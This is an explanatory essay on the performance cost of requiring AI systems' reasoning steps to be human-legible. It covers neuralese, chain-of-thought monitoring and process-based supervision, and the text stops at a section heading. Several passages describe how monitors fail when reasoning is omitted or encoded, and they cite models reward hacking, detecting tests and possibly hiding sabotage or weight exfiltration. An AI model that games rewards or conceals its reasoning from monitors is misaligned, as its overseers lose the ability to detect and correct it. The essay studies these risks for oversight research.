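# Performance and transparency when a system's task decomposition must be legible to humans

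## What a legible decomposition is and how its price is measured

Task decomposition is the way an artificial intelligence (AI) system splits a task into intermediate steps or subgoals. A program that writes software may list the functions it needs before it codes any of them, and a warehouse robot may head for one shelf and then another. Sometimes a person can read and check the steps, but sometimes they are patterns of numbers that happened to work well in training, and a person learns very little by inspecting them. Readable steps make a system easier to oversee, but they may also reduce its performance, since the most effective way to break up a problem may not be one that people would recognise. How much the requirement reduces performance depends heavily on what "readable" means and on which two systems one compares.

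Much of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. A *policy* is the system's rule for choosing an action in each situation. The *reward* is the score designers assign to what happens, and the *value* of a policy is the average reward it earns. A *subgoal* is an intermediate target, such as reaching a doorway on the way to a parcel. In hierarchical reinforcement learning, a high-level policy sets subgoals and a low-level policy chooses actions to reach them. Designers can reward only the final result (an outcome reward) or give a training signal on individual steps (process feedback).

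A *language model* is a neural network that has learned from large amounts of text to continue a passage, one fragment of a word at a time. Its *chain of thought* is the working it writes out before its answer. Some multi-step computation happens only in the network's internal numbers, and researchers call this *latent reasoning*.

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) treats a language model as a policy whose actions are reasoning steps. The state *s* is the question plus every step so far. The value V(*s*) is the probability that the model, continuing from *s*, reaches a given final answer, and Q(*s*, *a*) is the same probability once the model has taken step *a*. The step's *advantage* is Q(*s*, *a*) − V(*s*). Du and colleagues estimated it by having models finish the same problem 50 times from each point in the reasoning.

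### Legible, faithful and load-bearing steps

*Legibility* is how well a person or a weaker model can follow a step and spot an error in it. The emphasis on errors comes from *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024). Its formal definition requires the reader to accept correct work from a helpful system and reject incorrect work from any system of the same kind that tries to deceive. Fluent, plausible text can meet the first requirement without meeting the second.

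Researchers do not agree on who the reader should be. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, list earlier studies that relied on small verifier models, on human readers, or on an AI judge guessing what a human could follow. They measure legibility by giving a weaker model longer and longer opening portions of a stronger model's working and recording how often the weaker model can finish the problem. They also warn against equating legibility with brevity, since working that consists only of "the answer is 5" is short but shows none of the reasoning.

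A reader can verify a solution without knowing how the system arrived at it, and Kirchner and colleagues deliberately leave the system's actual process out of their definition. *Faithfulness* is the degree to which stated steps reflect the computation that produced the answer. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), reasoning is faithful when the question influences the answer through the chain of thought, and unfaithful when a shortcut from question to answer bypasses the text. According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), a faithful chain of thought need not put every internal computation into words, provided that the steps are causally relevant and the conclusion depends on them.

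A stated step that meets this last condition is *load-bearing*, meaning that the system needs it to reach its result. Some papers treat this as part of faithfulness, but *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026) separates the two, and its test shows why. Jia and Mu took problems that a model had solved correctly, altered one step of the working, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. The step was load-bearing if the error carried through to a wrong answer, and decorative if the model still reached the right one. With Gemma-2-9B, a small Google model, errors carried through in 3.9% of cases on grade-school mathematics and 40.9% on a set of harder reasoning problems. The alterations differed between the two sets, but the rate also rose steeply with difficulty in a matched comparison that used only numerical changes. The same model can therefore write decorative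 steps on one task and load-bearing steps on another. The test covers only the link from text to answer, not what happened inside the network when it wrote the text.

A reader also cannot tell from the wording which steps matter. Du and colleagues describe two self-checks in one solution to a geometry problem, both beginning with the thought that there might be an error. One did not change the model's chance of reaching its final answer, while the other found a wrong sign and raised that chance from about 52% to about 94%.

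### A delivery round planned three ways

Suppose a firm wants a system to plan one van's daily deliveries. There are a dozen parcels, a pharmacy that closes at noon, and a bridge that gets congested after three o'clock. The firm scores a day as 1 if every parcel arrives on time and 0 otherwise, so a planner's value is the share of days that score 1.

A *silent planner* is a neural network that takes in the addresses, deadlines and traffic and outputs an order of stops. It may well group the northern addresses together internally, but the dispatcher sees only the route. If the pharmacy comes late in the route, the dispatcher cannot tell whether the network failed to account for the deadline or traded it off against the traffic.

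An *explaining planner* is the same network with a language model attached. After the network has chosen the route, the language model writes out steps: pharmacy first, because it closes at noon; then the four addresses north of the river; then back over the bridge before three. The steps are legible because the dispatcher can check each one against the map, and checking them can expose a route that misses a deadline. But the network would have produced the same route if the language model had written something else, or nothing, so the steps match the network's computation only by luck. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) calls this post-hoc reasoning, meaning steps constructed afterwards to justify an answer that was already settled.

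A *written-plan planner* reverses the order. One component writes the list of steps, and a second component turns it into a route using only the list and a street map. If the dispatcher changes "pharmacy first" to "pharmacy last", the van goes to the pharmacy last. These steps are legible and load-bearing, so the dispatcher can prevent a bad route by striking out a bad step. They may still not be fully faithful, because they show how the route followed from the plan but not why the first component wrote that plan. It may have put north before south because of a quirk in its training data.

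If that first component passed on a string of 64 numbers instead of the list, the system would depend on the steps just as much, but the dispatcher could not read any of them. Some hierarchical reinforcement learning systems pass subgoals in this form.

The dispatcher also has other evidence, such as the van's position and the customers' complaints. *Monitorability* covers all this evidence. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Technical primer* (2026) defines it as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other available evidence. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) adds that it depends on the monitor as well as the system, so a more skilled dispatcher can learn more from the same list.

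### The ceiling and what training reaches

Call the set of all policies that a system could follow Π, and the subset with legible steps L. Write best(S) for the highest value that any policy in a set S achieves. Every member of L is also a member of Π, so

best(L) ≤ best(Π).

Requiring legibility cannot raise the maximum score, because a designer who may choose any policy in Π can also choose the best legible one. This is the simplest reason to expect a *legibility tax*, the performance lost or extra resources used because steps must be legible.

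The inequality allows the tax to be zero. *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) makes this point about predictive models, where accuracy and interpretability trade off only if no accurate model is interpretable. The tax also depends on how strictly L is defined. If the steps only have to be readable, the explaining planner qualifies. It produces the same routes as the silent planner, so the best achievable performance is unchanged as long as the dispatcher can check an explanation of the best route. If the system must also rely on the steps to produce its result, L shrinks and a gap may open. *The Price of Interpretability* (2019) lets the strictness vary. It considers models that a person can build up through a path of simple steps, counts the steps as one possible measure of complexity, and looks for the models that no other model beats on both accuracy and interpretability. The price is then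 a curve that shows the loss of accuracy at each level of strictness.

The inequality also compares policies on a single score. If the firm counts the routes that the dispatcher catches and repairs, it is scoring the planner and dispatcher together, and the planner with the higher maximum score when working alone may not have the higher combined score.

A more serious limit is that best(L) and best(Π) describe the best policies that exist, which training seldom finds. Training searches with finite data and computing power, and the policy it returns may be much worse than the best one. *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* (Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy, 2020) studies this for classifiers. It models the demand for interpretability as a restriction on learning, in which the learner picks the interpretable rule that makes the fewest errors on the training examples. The restriction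 may exclude the best rule, but it may also keep the learner from choosing a rule that fits a limited set of examples by chance. Accuracy can therefore fall or hold up, depending on the case. A system that learns by trial and error must also happen upon a good sequence of actions before any reward can reinforce it, and a smaller set of sensible subgoals may shorten that search.

Suppose the best possible van planner would succeed on 95% of days and the best possible legible one on 90%. The firm gives each kind of planner the same fixed training budget. The unrestricted planner has to discover useful groupings of addresses from a single score at the end of each day, and it reaches 60%. The legible planner starts from the districts that dispatchers already use and reaches 88%.

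| Invented example | Best possible policy | After the fixed training budget | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any steps allowed | 95% | 60% | 35 points |
| Legible steps only | 90% | 88% | 2 points |
| Legibility tax | 5 points | −28 points | |

The ceiling tax is 5 points. The trained tax is minus 28 points, which means that the requirement helped. Nothing here contradicts the inequality: the 88% policy was available to the unrestricted planner all along, and its training did not find it. The two taxes are linked by simple arithmetic:

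trained tax = ceiling tax + legible shortfall − unrestricted shortfall = 5 + 2 − 35 = −28.

The sign of the trained tax can change with the training budget. If ten times as much training brought the planners to 93% and 90% (again invented figures), the trained tax would be plus 3 points. An experiment's finding that a legibility tax does or does not exist therefore applies only to the amount of training used. A negative result at a small budget does not show that the ceiling tax is zero, and a proof that the ceiling tax is positive is not enough for the firm to decide which planner to buy this year.

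### Accuracy, computing and time

The phrase "legibility tax" comes from "alignment tax", the extra burden of making an AI system do what people want. *Alignment Tax*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, counts extra developer time, extra computing and lost performance as part of this burden. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* traces the older phrase to a 2019 talk by the researcher Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky.

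In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022), Jan Leike, who then led the safety team at OpenAI, describes a performance tax (the aligned model scores lower), a development tax (researchers' time, computing and payment for human feedback) and a time-to-deployment tax (the months it takes to turn a raw model into a usable one). The essay does not use the term "legibility tax". Kirchner and colleagues used it two years later, citing Leike, for the accuracy their model lost when they trained it to produce checkable solutions. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, credit the term to Kirchner and colleagues' paper.

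Leike also proposed a way to convert lost accuracy into extra computing. If a model needs T% more computing at the time of use to match the unaligned model's performance, the tax is T%. A model that must always produce two answers and keep the better one has a 100% tax. For a model that produces four answers on 10% of tasks, Leike's essay gives a tax of 40%, but a correction posted at *Linkpost Jan Leike on three kinds of alignment taxes* gives 30%, because four times the computing on 10% of tasks plus the normal amount on 90% makes 130% of the original total. By the same method, a legible van planner that had to draw up two plans each morning to match the silent one's punctuality would have a 100% tax in computing and none in punctuality.

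OpenAI describes a choice of this kind for language models. Its researchers found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can come close to the performance of a larger model that reasons briefly, and is easier to monitor. They call the extra computing and sometimes slightly lower capability a monitorability tax. With a development tax, the van firm might instead pay dispatchers for months to mark good and bad steps, then run a planner that costs no more per day than its rival.

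How large a tax is tolerable depends on the setting. Leike thought even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers could move to a cheaper rival. A much larger tax is tolerable for AI systems that do safety research. If that research would cost 1% of a new model's development budget without the tax, a 1,000% tax would raise it to only 11%.

### Three positions

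There are three main positions on what designers should do. The first is to let a system choose its own steps, on the ground that human-readable steps limit performance. The second is to require steps that people can follow and accept the lost performance in exchange for catching errors. The third is that the trade-off is small or avoidable, so designers can often have both. There was a similar, older debate about predictive models. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes one camp that expects accuracy to fall as explainability rises and another that considers this trade-off uncommon in practice. The three positions differ partly over questions of fact. How much performance is lost after realistic training, as opposed to at the best achievable performance, and does the loss grow as systems become more capable? Does the system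 need the readable steps to reach its answer, and do they reflect its real computation? If not, a designer may give up performance and get little oversight in return. Can one model solve the problem while another makes the solution checkable? And will chains of thought remain useful to monitors, given that Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, expect them to become less useful as models scale?

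## The case for letting a system choose its own steps

Researchers who would let training determine a system's steps start with the history of their field, where systems built around human ideas of how to solve a problem have often lost to systems that used more computing power to find their own methods. More recent arguments are about whether words that people developed for talking to each other are a good medium for a machine's intermediate steps.

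### From human games to self-play

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, made the best-known version of the historical argument in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He reviewed 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that exploit growing computing power eventually outperform other methods by a large margin. The chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. Each time, Sutton found, human knowledge helped at first, but progress then leveled off and a method based on search and learning eventually overtook it. In the van example, the legible planner likewise led after a small training budget but would have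 trailed after a larger one.

The game of Go supplied further evidence. DeepMind's AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves of human experts, then improved by playing against itself. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, began with random moves and knew only the rules. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues report in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that it overtook the 2016 program after 36 hours of training and beat it 100–0 after three days. A larger version, trained for 40 days, won 89–11 against AlphaGo Master, which had used human data and hand-designed features and had beaten top professionals 60–0 online. In *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) attributed the new program's strength to its being "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge".

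The 100–0 score exaggerates the effect of dropping human games, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network. Silver and colleagues found that two design changes were worth about 600 Elo points each, where a 200-point lead means a 75% chance of winning. They therefore trained a second network of the same design to predict expert moves. It started out stronger than the self-taught program and remained better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught program beat it within the first 24 hours of training. The second network never played against itself. The match with Master is therefore a closer test of whether human games help a program that also learns by self-play, since Master combined human data with much the same algorithm and design as AlphaGo Zero.

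Go is an unusually favourable case because the rules are exact, each game has a clear winner, and a computer can easily play millions of games. VentureBeat's *The era of experience will unleash self-learning AI agents across the web* acknowledges that earlier self-taught agents worked only in very constrained settings such as board games, but predicts that this will change now that agents can operate computers and learn from the results.

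Second, the Go matches tested the effect of training on human examples, not the effect of making a system's steps readable. The 2016 program's network was no easier to read than AlphaGo Zero's. Sutton warns against designers supplying the content of a system's thinking, and his warning would not apply to a system that discovered its own plans by trial and error and wrote them in English. The case against legibility therefore needs a separate argument about language.

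### How much a written step can carry

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Sutton make the case for letting a system choose its own steps. They accept that a language model that writes notes to itself can in principle carry out any procedure, but they doubt that human language is the best medium for it. They write that "more efficient mechanisms of thought surely exist" (quoted in TechTalks, *Are we at the cusp of a new era for artificial intelligence?*, 2025) and that a system that learns from experience could discover them.

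One such medium is usually called *neuralese*. According to Langtree's *Neuralese Recurrence* (2026), the word first appeared in AI research for numeric messages that cooperating agents had invented to communicate with each other, and that researchers could read only after building a translator. It now usually refers to latent reasoning in language models. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs*, a forum post covering arguments for and against such a change, defines it as reasoning in "long opaque chains of recurrence", where recurrence means feeding a network's output back into it as input.

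The argument from bandwidth depends on how today's models work. Nearly all leading language models are *transformers*, which pass each token (a word or fragment of a word) through a fixed stack of layers. Between layers, the model's working state is a long list of numbers called the *hidden state*. At the top of the stack the model converts this list into a probability for every token in its vocabulary and picks one, and only that token goes back in at the bottom. A choice among 100,000 tokens carries at most

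log₂(100,000) ≈ 16.6 bits.

A hidden state of 4,096 numbers, each stored in sixteen bits, has room for

4,096 × 16 = 65,536 bits,

or nearly 4,000 times as much. *An idea for avoiding neuralese architectures* quotes a calculation of this kind from *AI 2027*, a scenario of how AI might develop.

The usable difference is much smaller, because the larger figure is what the numbers could store, and a network uses only part of that capacity. Many of the numbers vary together, their last digits are mostly rounding noise, and later layers can use only the distinctions they have been trained to detect. A model can also write hundreds of tokens, and it can use the hidden states from all the earlier ones when processing each new one. The restriction is narrower than the arithmetic suggests. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) explain in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that text is the only route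 by which information can get from a transformer's later layers back to its earlier ones. Without written steps, the model can still use much of its earlier computation, but it cannot keep building on its own finished results.

Rounding a hidden state to one token may also lose little that matters. If a thousand slightly different states all call for the same next step, a single token can stand for all of them. *13 Arguments* gives this reply, then counters, in a point adapted from the researcher Eric Drexler, that it would be strange if the best language for machines that can use such rich vectors were made of tokens for "mouth noises".

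A system can use the extra room to keep several options open. *Worries about latent reasoning in LLMs* describes Coconut, an experimental method in which a model passes its hidden state back to itself in place of words. A single "continuous thought" can encode several possible next steps, so the model can explore them side by side. A van planner that writes out its reasoning can consider both "pharmacy first" and "northern addresses first", but it has to spell out one after the other, which takes time and space. TechTalks' *Why LLMs should stop thinking out loud (and what comes after chain-of-thought)* (2026) argues that long written reasoning slows models down, uses more computing and memory, and fills up the limited amount of text a model can take into account.

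The best objection to the bandwidth argument is that discrete text limits the build-up of error. When a model passes numbers from step to step, small errors carry over. If each step enlarged an error by 5%, it would be about 130 times its original size after 100 steps. Picking a token removes any error too small to change the choice, much as a digital recording survives repeated copying better than an analogue tape. Supporters of latent reasoning can answer that the discrete symbols need not be English, and that a network could learn to round off its own states. But *13 Arguments* points out that rounding would give up part of the bandwidth that motivated the switch from text.

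### What an outcome reward leaves out

The argument from selection applies even to a model that never stops writing text. Two pieces of working that reach the same answer earn the same outcome reward, however different they are to read. Suppose a model solves a share *p* of its problems when it reasons in plain English and a share *p* + *ε* when it uses a private shorthand, and that it uses the shorthand a fraction *q* of the time. Its average reward is

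(1 − *q*)*p* + *q*(*p* + *ε*) = *p* + *qε*.

If *ε* is positive, however small, using the shorthand more often raises the reward, so training will push the model to use it more. The formula does not include readability. If *ε* is zero, the reward favours neither shorthand nor English.

Korbak and colleagues accept this reasoning and treat it as a warning. They observe that training shaped earlier language models almost entirely through data that people had written or judged. Outcome-based reinforcement learning doesn't rely on such data, so the more developers use it, the further a model's working could drift from readable English. Andresen's *How AI Is Learning to Think in Secret* discusses a published example of working from OpenAI's o3 model that includes the phrase "synergy customizing illusions". The example shows that a model's wording can drift, but not that the odd wording improved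 the model's score.

OpenAI has tried to benefit from leaving the chain of thought ungraded. Its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), explains in *An Alien Mind* that a model has no direct incentive to hide bad intentions in a chain of thought that training never grades directly. An ungraded chain of thought may therefore conceal less, but training does not keep it readable.

Pretraining on human text, which comes before any reinforcement learning, provides some protection for legibility. Korbak and colleagues think it gives a model a strong tendency to use its chain of thought much as people use language. *13 Arguments* credits the researcher James Chua with the view that natural language is a strong *local optimum*, meaning that small departures from it make performance worse, even if a distant alternative would be better. In the formula above, *ε* would be negative for the first few steps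 away from English, so training that moves by small steps might never reach the better shorthand. Developers also lack a library of continuous thoughts to pretrain on like the one they have for text. And since users want essays, emails and code, a model that reasoned in something remote from language would have to translate its conclusions at the end.

A reader's comment on the post adds that text may help the model itself. A model can reread its reasoning, find the step where it went wrong and train on a corrected version, but it is unclear whether it could do this with vectors. The post's author replied that latent models might eventually learn to reflect on their own states too, though perhaps with more difficulty.

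How long pretraining's influence lasts depends on how much training follows it. According to *13 Arguments*, AI companies until recently used about 100 times as much computing power for pretraining as for later training, but xAI seemed to imply in its Grok 4 announcement that it used roughly equal amounts. The objection is therefore strong for models that learn mainly from human text and weakens as reinforcement learning makes up more of the training.

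### Steps without human names

A system that performs about as well as people can probably describe its steps in human terms, because people have had to solve the same problems. Once it performs better, some of its most useful steps may be ones that people have never needed to name. AlphaGo Zero discovered several standard corner sequences that professionals play and later came to prefer previously unknown variations. Another network predicted human moves more accurately than AlphaGo Zero but played worse, which led Silver and colleagues to suggest that the self-taught program was learning a strategy qualitatively different from human play.

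Their paper also contains evidence for the other side. Starting from nothing, AlphaGo Zero arrived at many ideas that Go players already had names for, including openings, tactics, initiative, influence and territory. Any player can follow the moves of an unfamiliar corner sequence on a board, but may not understand why it works. Go therefore better supports the claim that a superhuman system's reasons will be hard to follow than the claim that its steps will be.

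The case for letting a system choose its own steps depends largely on how well human concepts suit intelligent thought in general. If they suit it well, training may lead systems to similar concepts. Evidence from people is mixed. Langtree notes that people with severe aphasia, a loss of language, can still do arithmetic, reason logically and play chess. *13 Arguments* adds that some people report having no inner monologue, but that most people cannot help thinking in words and often find it useful to write their thoughts down. The post treats such analogies as weak evidence about language models, which is sensible because people and models learn so differently.

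As models become more capable, they can also need fewer written steps. Pachocki reports that better pretraining makes OpenAI's models "much smarter even without using verbalized reasoning". In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff found that the length of task models can complete without any chain of thought has doubled roughly every year.

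Korbak and colleagues describe an architectural constraint that limits how far this can go. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so a sufficiently long chain of dependent steps must at some point pass through text. Better models can do more before they have to write anything down, so fewer tasks require it, and those tasks are harder. But developers can remove the limit only by changing the architecture.

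### The cost of training in sequence

Such a change would make training slower and could make it less stable. During pretraining the whole passage is already available, so a transformer can work on every position at once. A model that passes its hidden state from each position to the next must work through them in order, so a passage of 1,000 tokens takes a thousand consecutive steps instead of one parallel pass. Long chains of recurrence also tend to make the training signal unstable, a problem researchers have known about for 30 years. Training runs rarely last more than six months, according to *13 Arguments*, so a model that takes longer over each batch trains on less data.

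The post describes two ways around these drawbacks. One group of researchers sent the training signal back through only the last few rounds of recurrence. Coconut started with an ordinary transformer pretrained in parallel and converted it afterwards. At the time of the post, neither approach had worked at large scale. The disadvantage is smaller in reinforcement learning, where a model has to produce its attempts one token at a time anyway, so the shift towards that kind of training makes recurrence more practical.

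Developers can also repeat layers instead of linking positions. In a *looped transformer*, each token passes through some layers several times before the model picks the next token. This technique, also called *recurrent depth*, lets a model do more computation per token without writing it out, while still processing a passage's positions in parallel during pretraining. It is a partial step towards neuralese, because the model still writes tokens and takes them back as input.

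### The neuralese debate of 2025 and 2026

Silver and Sutton are the most prominent researchers who recommend letting systems discover their own ways of thinking. Silver has since left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, a company based on this idea, and its first funding round was reportedly around one billion dollars, according to *Learning from experience* (2026). rustj notes in *The Shape of the Ask* that Silver repeated in an April 2026 interview that dependence on human data fundamentally limits language models.

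Many others who take a move to neuralese seriously would like to prevent it. In a July 2025 paper with contributors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several safety organisations, Korbak and colleagues listed latent reasoning among the threats to monitoring and asked developers to weigh the loss of monitoring when choosing an architecture. When *13 Arguments* appeared, a prediction market gave a 47% chance that early transformative AI systems would primarily use text. The post's author was slightly more optimistic about transformers, but not confident.

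In September 2026, *The Information* reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in its new model, Astra. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, said that if this was true it "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date" (Hashim, 2026, *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote on X that the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines, and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network called the move "potentially reckless". Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*, reports both reactions and adds that several experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies following OpenAI and going further.

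Pachocki did not deny that Astra used recurrence. He answered that the depth of its computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", OpenAI's 2023 model, and that OpenAI had limited the technique to keep the reasoning legible. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, points out that people on both sides of this dispute co-wrote the 2025 paper. They included Pachocki, Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and one of the critics.

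Pachocki's figure can be compared with the definition in *13 Arguments*, which reserves the word neuralese for models that perform more than about 10,000 serial operations without passing through text. The post estimates 470 operations per token for Qwen3-235B, a deep open model with 94 layers. If GPT-4 was roughly as deep, a model twice as deep would perform about a thousand, far below the threshold. But *What is neuralese?*, an essay critical of OpenAI, objects that outsiders have no direct evidence for the company's number, and that depth may be a setting OpenAI can raise later. Redwood Research has since defined a measure of this serial computation in *An operationalization of opaque serial depth*, which accompanies a proposal that companies disclose how much latent reasoning their architectures allow.

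OpenAI acknowledges in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* reports that Tomek Korbak, who had by then joined the company, attributed this to the models' growing intelligence and not to changes in architecture. If he is right, a developer that rejects neuralese altogether may still see its models' written steps become less informative as the models improve.

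## The case for requiring steps that people can follow

A designer can accept that legible steps lower a system's score and still require them. The score records only what the designer thought to measure, and a more capable system has more ways to raise it without doing what anyone wanted. Readable steps give people a chance to notice when a system is doing this before it causes harm.

### What an overseer can do with readable steps

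Suppose the van firm counts a parcel as on time when the driver's handset marks it as delivered. A planner trained on that count may discover that the driver can mark six parcels at noon and drop them off in the evening, and the day will still score 1. A dispatcher who sees only the order of stops can't detect this, but one who reads "mark the northern parcels as delivered at 11:55" can remove the step before the van leaves. If nobody reads the list until customers complain, the firm can still use it to find out what happened. And when a route fails for an innocent reason, such as an old map that shows a closed road as open, the firm can find the faulty step and correct it.

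These uses require different properties of the steps. Legibility is enough for finding a mistake in a plan. Striking out a step works only if the system's behavior depends on that step, and investigating why the planner chose a route requires steps that faithfully reflect how it made the choice.

Readable steps matter most when nobody can check the result. A dispatcher knows by evening whether the parcels arrived, but a health ministry can't wait 30 years to check a forecast of a vaccine's effects. It has to judge the forecast by the evidence and reasoning behind it.

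How large a tax is worth paying depends on how bad the failures are. Take the value of one ordinary task as 1, and suppose that requiring legible steps reduces it by *t*. A fraction *f* of the system's plans would each do harm *H*, and an overseer who reads the steps stops a share *c* of those plans. Leaving aside the cost of reading, the requirement pays for itself when

*c* × *f* × *H* > *t*.

If one plan in 10,000 would do as much harm as 1,000 tasks do good (invented figures), the expected harm per task is 10% of the task's value. An overseer who stops 60% of these harmful plans saves 6% of that value, enough to justify a 5% loss in performance from requiring legible steps. One who stops 40% saves only 4%, which is not enough. If the harm were a thousand times greater, stopping even 1% of the harmful plans would save as much as the whole task is worth. The case for legibility is therefore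 strongest where rare failures would be disastrous. It fails if the overseer stops almost none of the harmful plans (*c* is close to zero), for example because the dangerous part never appears in the steps.

### Supervising the process

Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun made a general argument for legible steps in a 2022 essay for Ought, a non-profit research organisation. They place machine learning systems on a spectrum from process-based to outcome-based. Ought defines process-based systems as ones built on "human-understandable task decompositions", with direct supervision of the reasoning steps. Developers train outcome-based systems *end to end*, adjusting every part at once to improve the final result.

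Dividing a system into parts with sensible names does not make it process-based. DeepMind's MuZero, which learned Go, chess and shogi without human data, has a component that looks like a model of the world because it takes a state and a move and computes the next state. But training adjusted all of MuZero's components together to increase reward, so the numbers passed between them need not represent anything a person would recognise.

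The essay contrasts this with the James Webb Space Telescope. Engineers expected the telescope to work because they understood its modules and deployment plan well, not because they had watched many similar telescopes succeed. Stuhlmüller and Byun wanted to automate literature reviews in a similar way. To find out whether iron supplements would help a particular person, a system might clarify the question, search for studies, discard those with a high risk of bias and combine the rest. People can demonstrate and correct each step without knowing the final answer.

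Requiring steps that people can follow could make AI useful for tasks where outcome data are scarce, such as making wise policy or forecasting events in 2050. Stuhlmüller and Byun think society most needs help with these tasks. If training depends on outcomes, AI will improve faster at tasks whose results developers can easily measure, such as keeping people watching a video or persuading them in a short conversation.

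They also expect outcome-based systems to become dangerous as they grow more capable. Any measurable outcome is a stand-in for what people want. A system that optimises its score well enough will eventually compromise a sensor or corrupt an institution if that is an easier way to score highly than doing the job. A component has less opportunity to do this if people understand it and developers train it only for its own local role.

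Stuhlmüller and Byun write that on any one metric, developers could "almost always do better through end-to-end training". A team might start with a meaningful decomposition, tune the whole system on a global metric, and soon find that the components make no sense in isolation. This happened in both computer vision and language processing, where the structured systems that lost out were much worse on standard benchmarks. Stuhlmüller and Byun therefore accept much of Sutton's historical account. They still hope people will choose process-based systems for the most important uses, provided researchers have made those systems good enough by then.

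### Factored cognition

People can supervise the steps of a long task only if each step is short and makes sense on its own. The *factored cognition* hypothesis is that people or machines can solve hard problems by splitting them into such steps, with each contributor working on a small piece and knowing little about the rest.

Ought's *Factored Cognition* introduces the idea with a thought experiment. You have 15 minutes to answer a question, but you can delegate up to 100 tasks to fast copies of yourself, who also have 15 minutes each and reply instantly. Each copy can then have 100 assistants of its own. With two levels of assistants there are

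1 + 100 + 10,000 = 10,101

workers, who together put in about 2,500 hours, more than a year of full-time work. A third level raises the total to more than a century. The hypothesis is that many short, separate efforts can replace one mind that thinks about a problem for years.

Stuhlmüller described how this could work in a 2018 talk for Ought. Each person receives a question in a separate workspace and can either answer it or send sub-questions to other people. They see only their own question and the replies to their sub-questions, although they can pass along pointers to large objects such as a book. For example, to multiply two large numbers, one person breaks the problem into smaller multiplications and adds up the answers. Because the workers are isolated and have little time, they don't build up unrecorded understanding, and everything one step contributes to another is in a message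 an overseer can read. A bad result could arise only through a series of steps that people had endorsed. Stuhlmüller called this "far from a guarantee" of good behaviour, but a much better starting point than training on results.

The scheme can in principle run any algorithm, so it fails on a problem only if people working in 15-minute pieces could not come up with the right one. Ought has since tested a small version, in which participants judged single steps of arguments about film reviews.

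Human workers are too slow and expensive for trees of this size, so Ought planned to train machine learning systems to imitate them. If a system imitates each small step, an overseer can still read the tree. But Ought also planned to train systems on only the top-level questions and final answers. A reader of the talk objected that this discards the steps, and asked why anyone would write them out. The steps might still produce better training data, but the resulting system would be as opaque as any other.

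### The unplanned readability of chains of thought

Ought proposed designing systems around readable steps, but language models that reason in text acquired such steps largely by accident. In the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak recalls that researchers a decade earlier had expected AI agents to be black boxes that reasoned in high-dimensional vector spaces. Overseers would have seen the agents' behaviour but not their goals or plans. Instead, the field ended up with models that reason in natural language before they act.

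Korbak and colleagues argue that developers should monitor models' chains of thought while this is still possible. When training rewards only final answers, the chain of thought may contain things that would be penalised in the answer, such as an intention to cheat. An automated monitor can flag suspicious cases, and the developer can then block the action, substitute a safer one or look more closely.

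One reason they give to expect useful evidence in the text is that a transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it has to write down some intermediate results on a sufficiently hard task. People can understand what current models write, but the architecture does not guarantee this, and these models could in principle use ordinary words with private meanings.

The need to reason in text matters for safety because the worst harms probably require planning. Sabotaging a project without detection, or copying a model's weights out of a company's computers, would involve many dependent steps, and a model would have to work through some of them in text. Korbak and colleagues do not claim that these would include the incriminating steps. A model might write down only the innocent part of its reasoning and do the rest internally. Some dangerous actions may also need little reasoning, especially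 once people routinely trust AI systems with high-stakes work.

The other reason is propensity, meaning that models often write out their reasoning even when they could manage without it. Models that exploited flaws in their tests have written phrases such as "Let's hack", and researchers have read chains of thought to discover that a model had memorised an answer or detected that it was being tested. Korbak and colleagues say it is unclear how much of this success came from necessity and how much from propensity. The distinction is important because changes in training could remove the propensity, while the necessity would remain unless the model's abilities or architecture changed.

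Newer models can do more without written steps. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) distinguishes three ways monitoring can fail: the text leaves out the relevant information, the text contains it in a form that is hard to understand, or the text is clear but the monitor misjudges it. The first failure is the most serious because no monitor can recover information the text omits. The same paper found that training models for monitorability improved it across several settings, but did not establish how well the gains would hold up under further training or deliberate evasion.

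None of this makes monitoring sufficient on its own, and Korbak and colleagues recommend it only as an addition to other safety methods. If a developer's system already produces readable text, a monitor that catches some misbehaviour is worth having even if it misses a lot.

### Myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval

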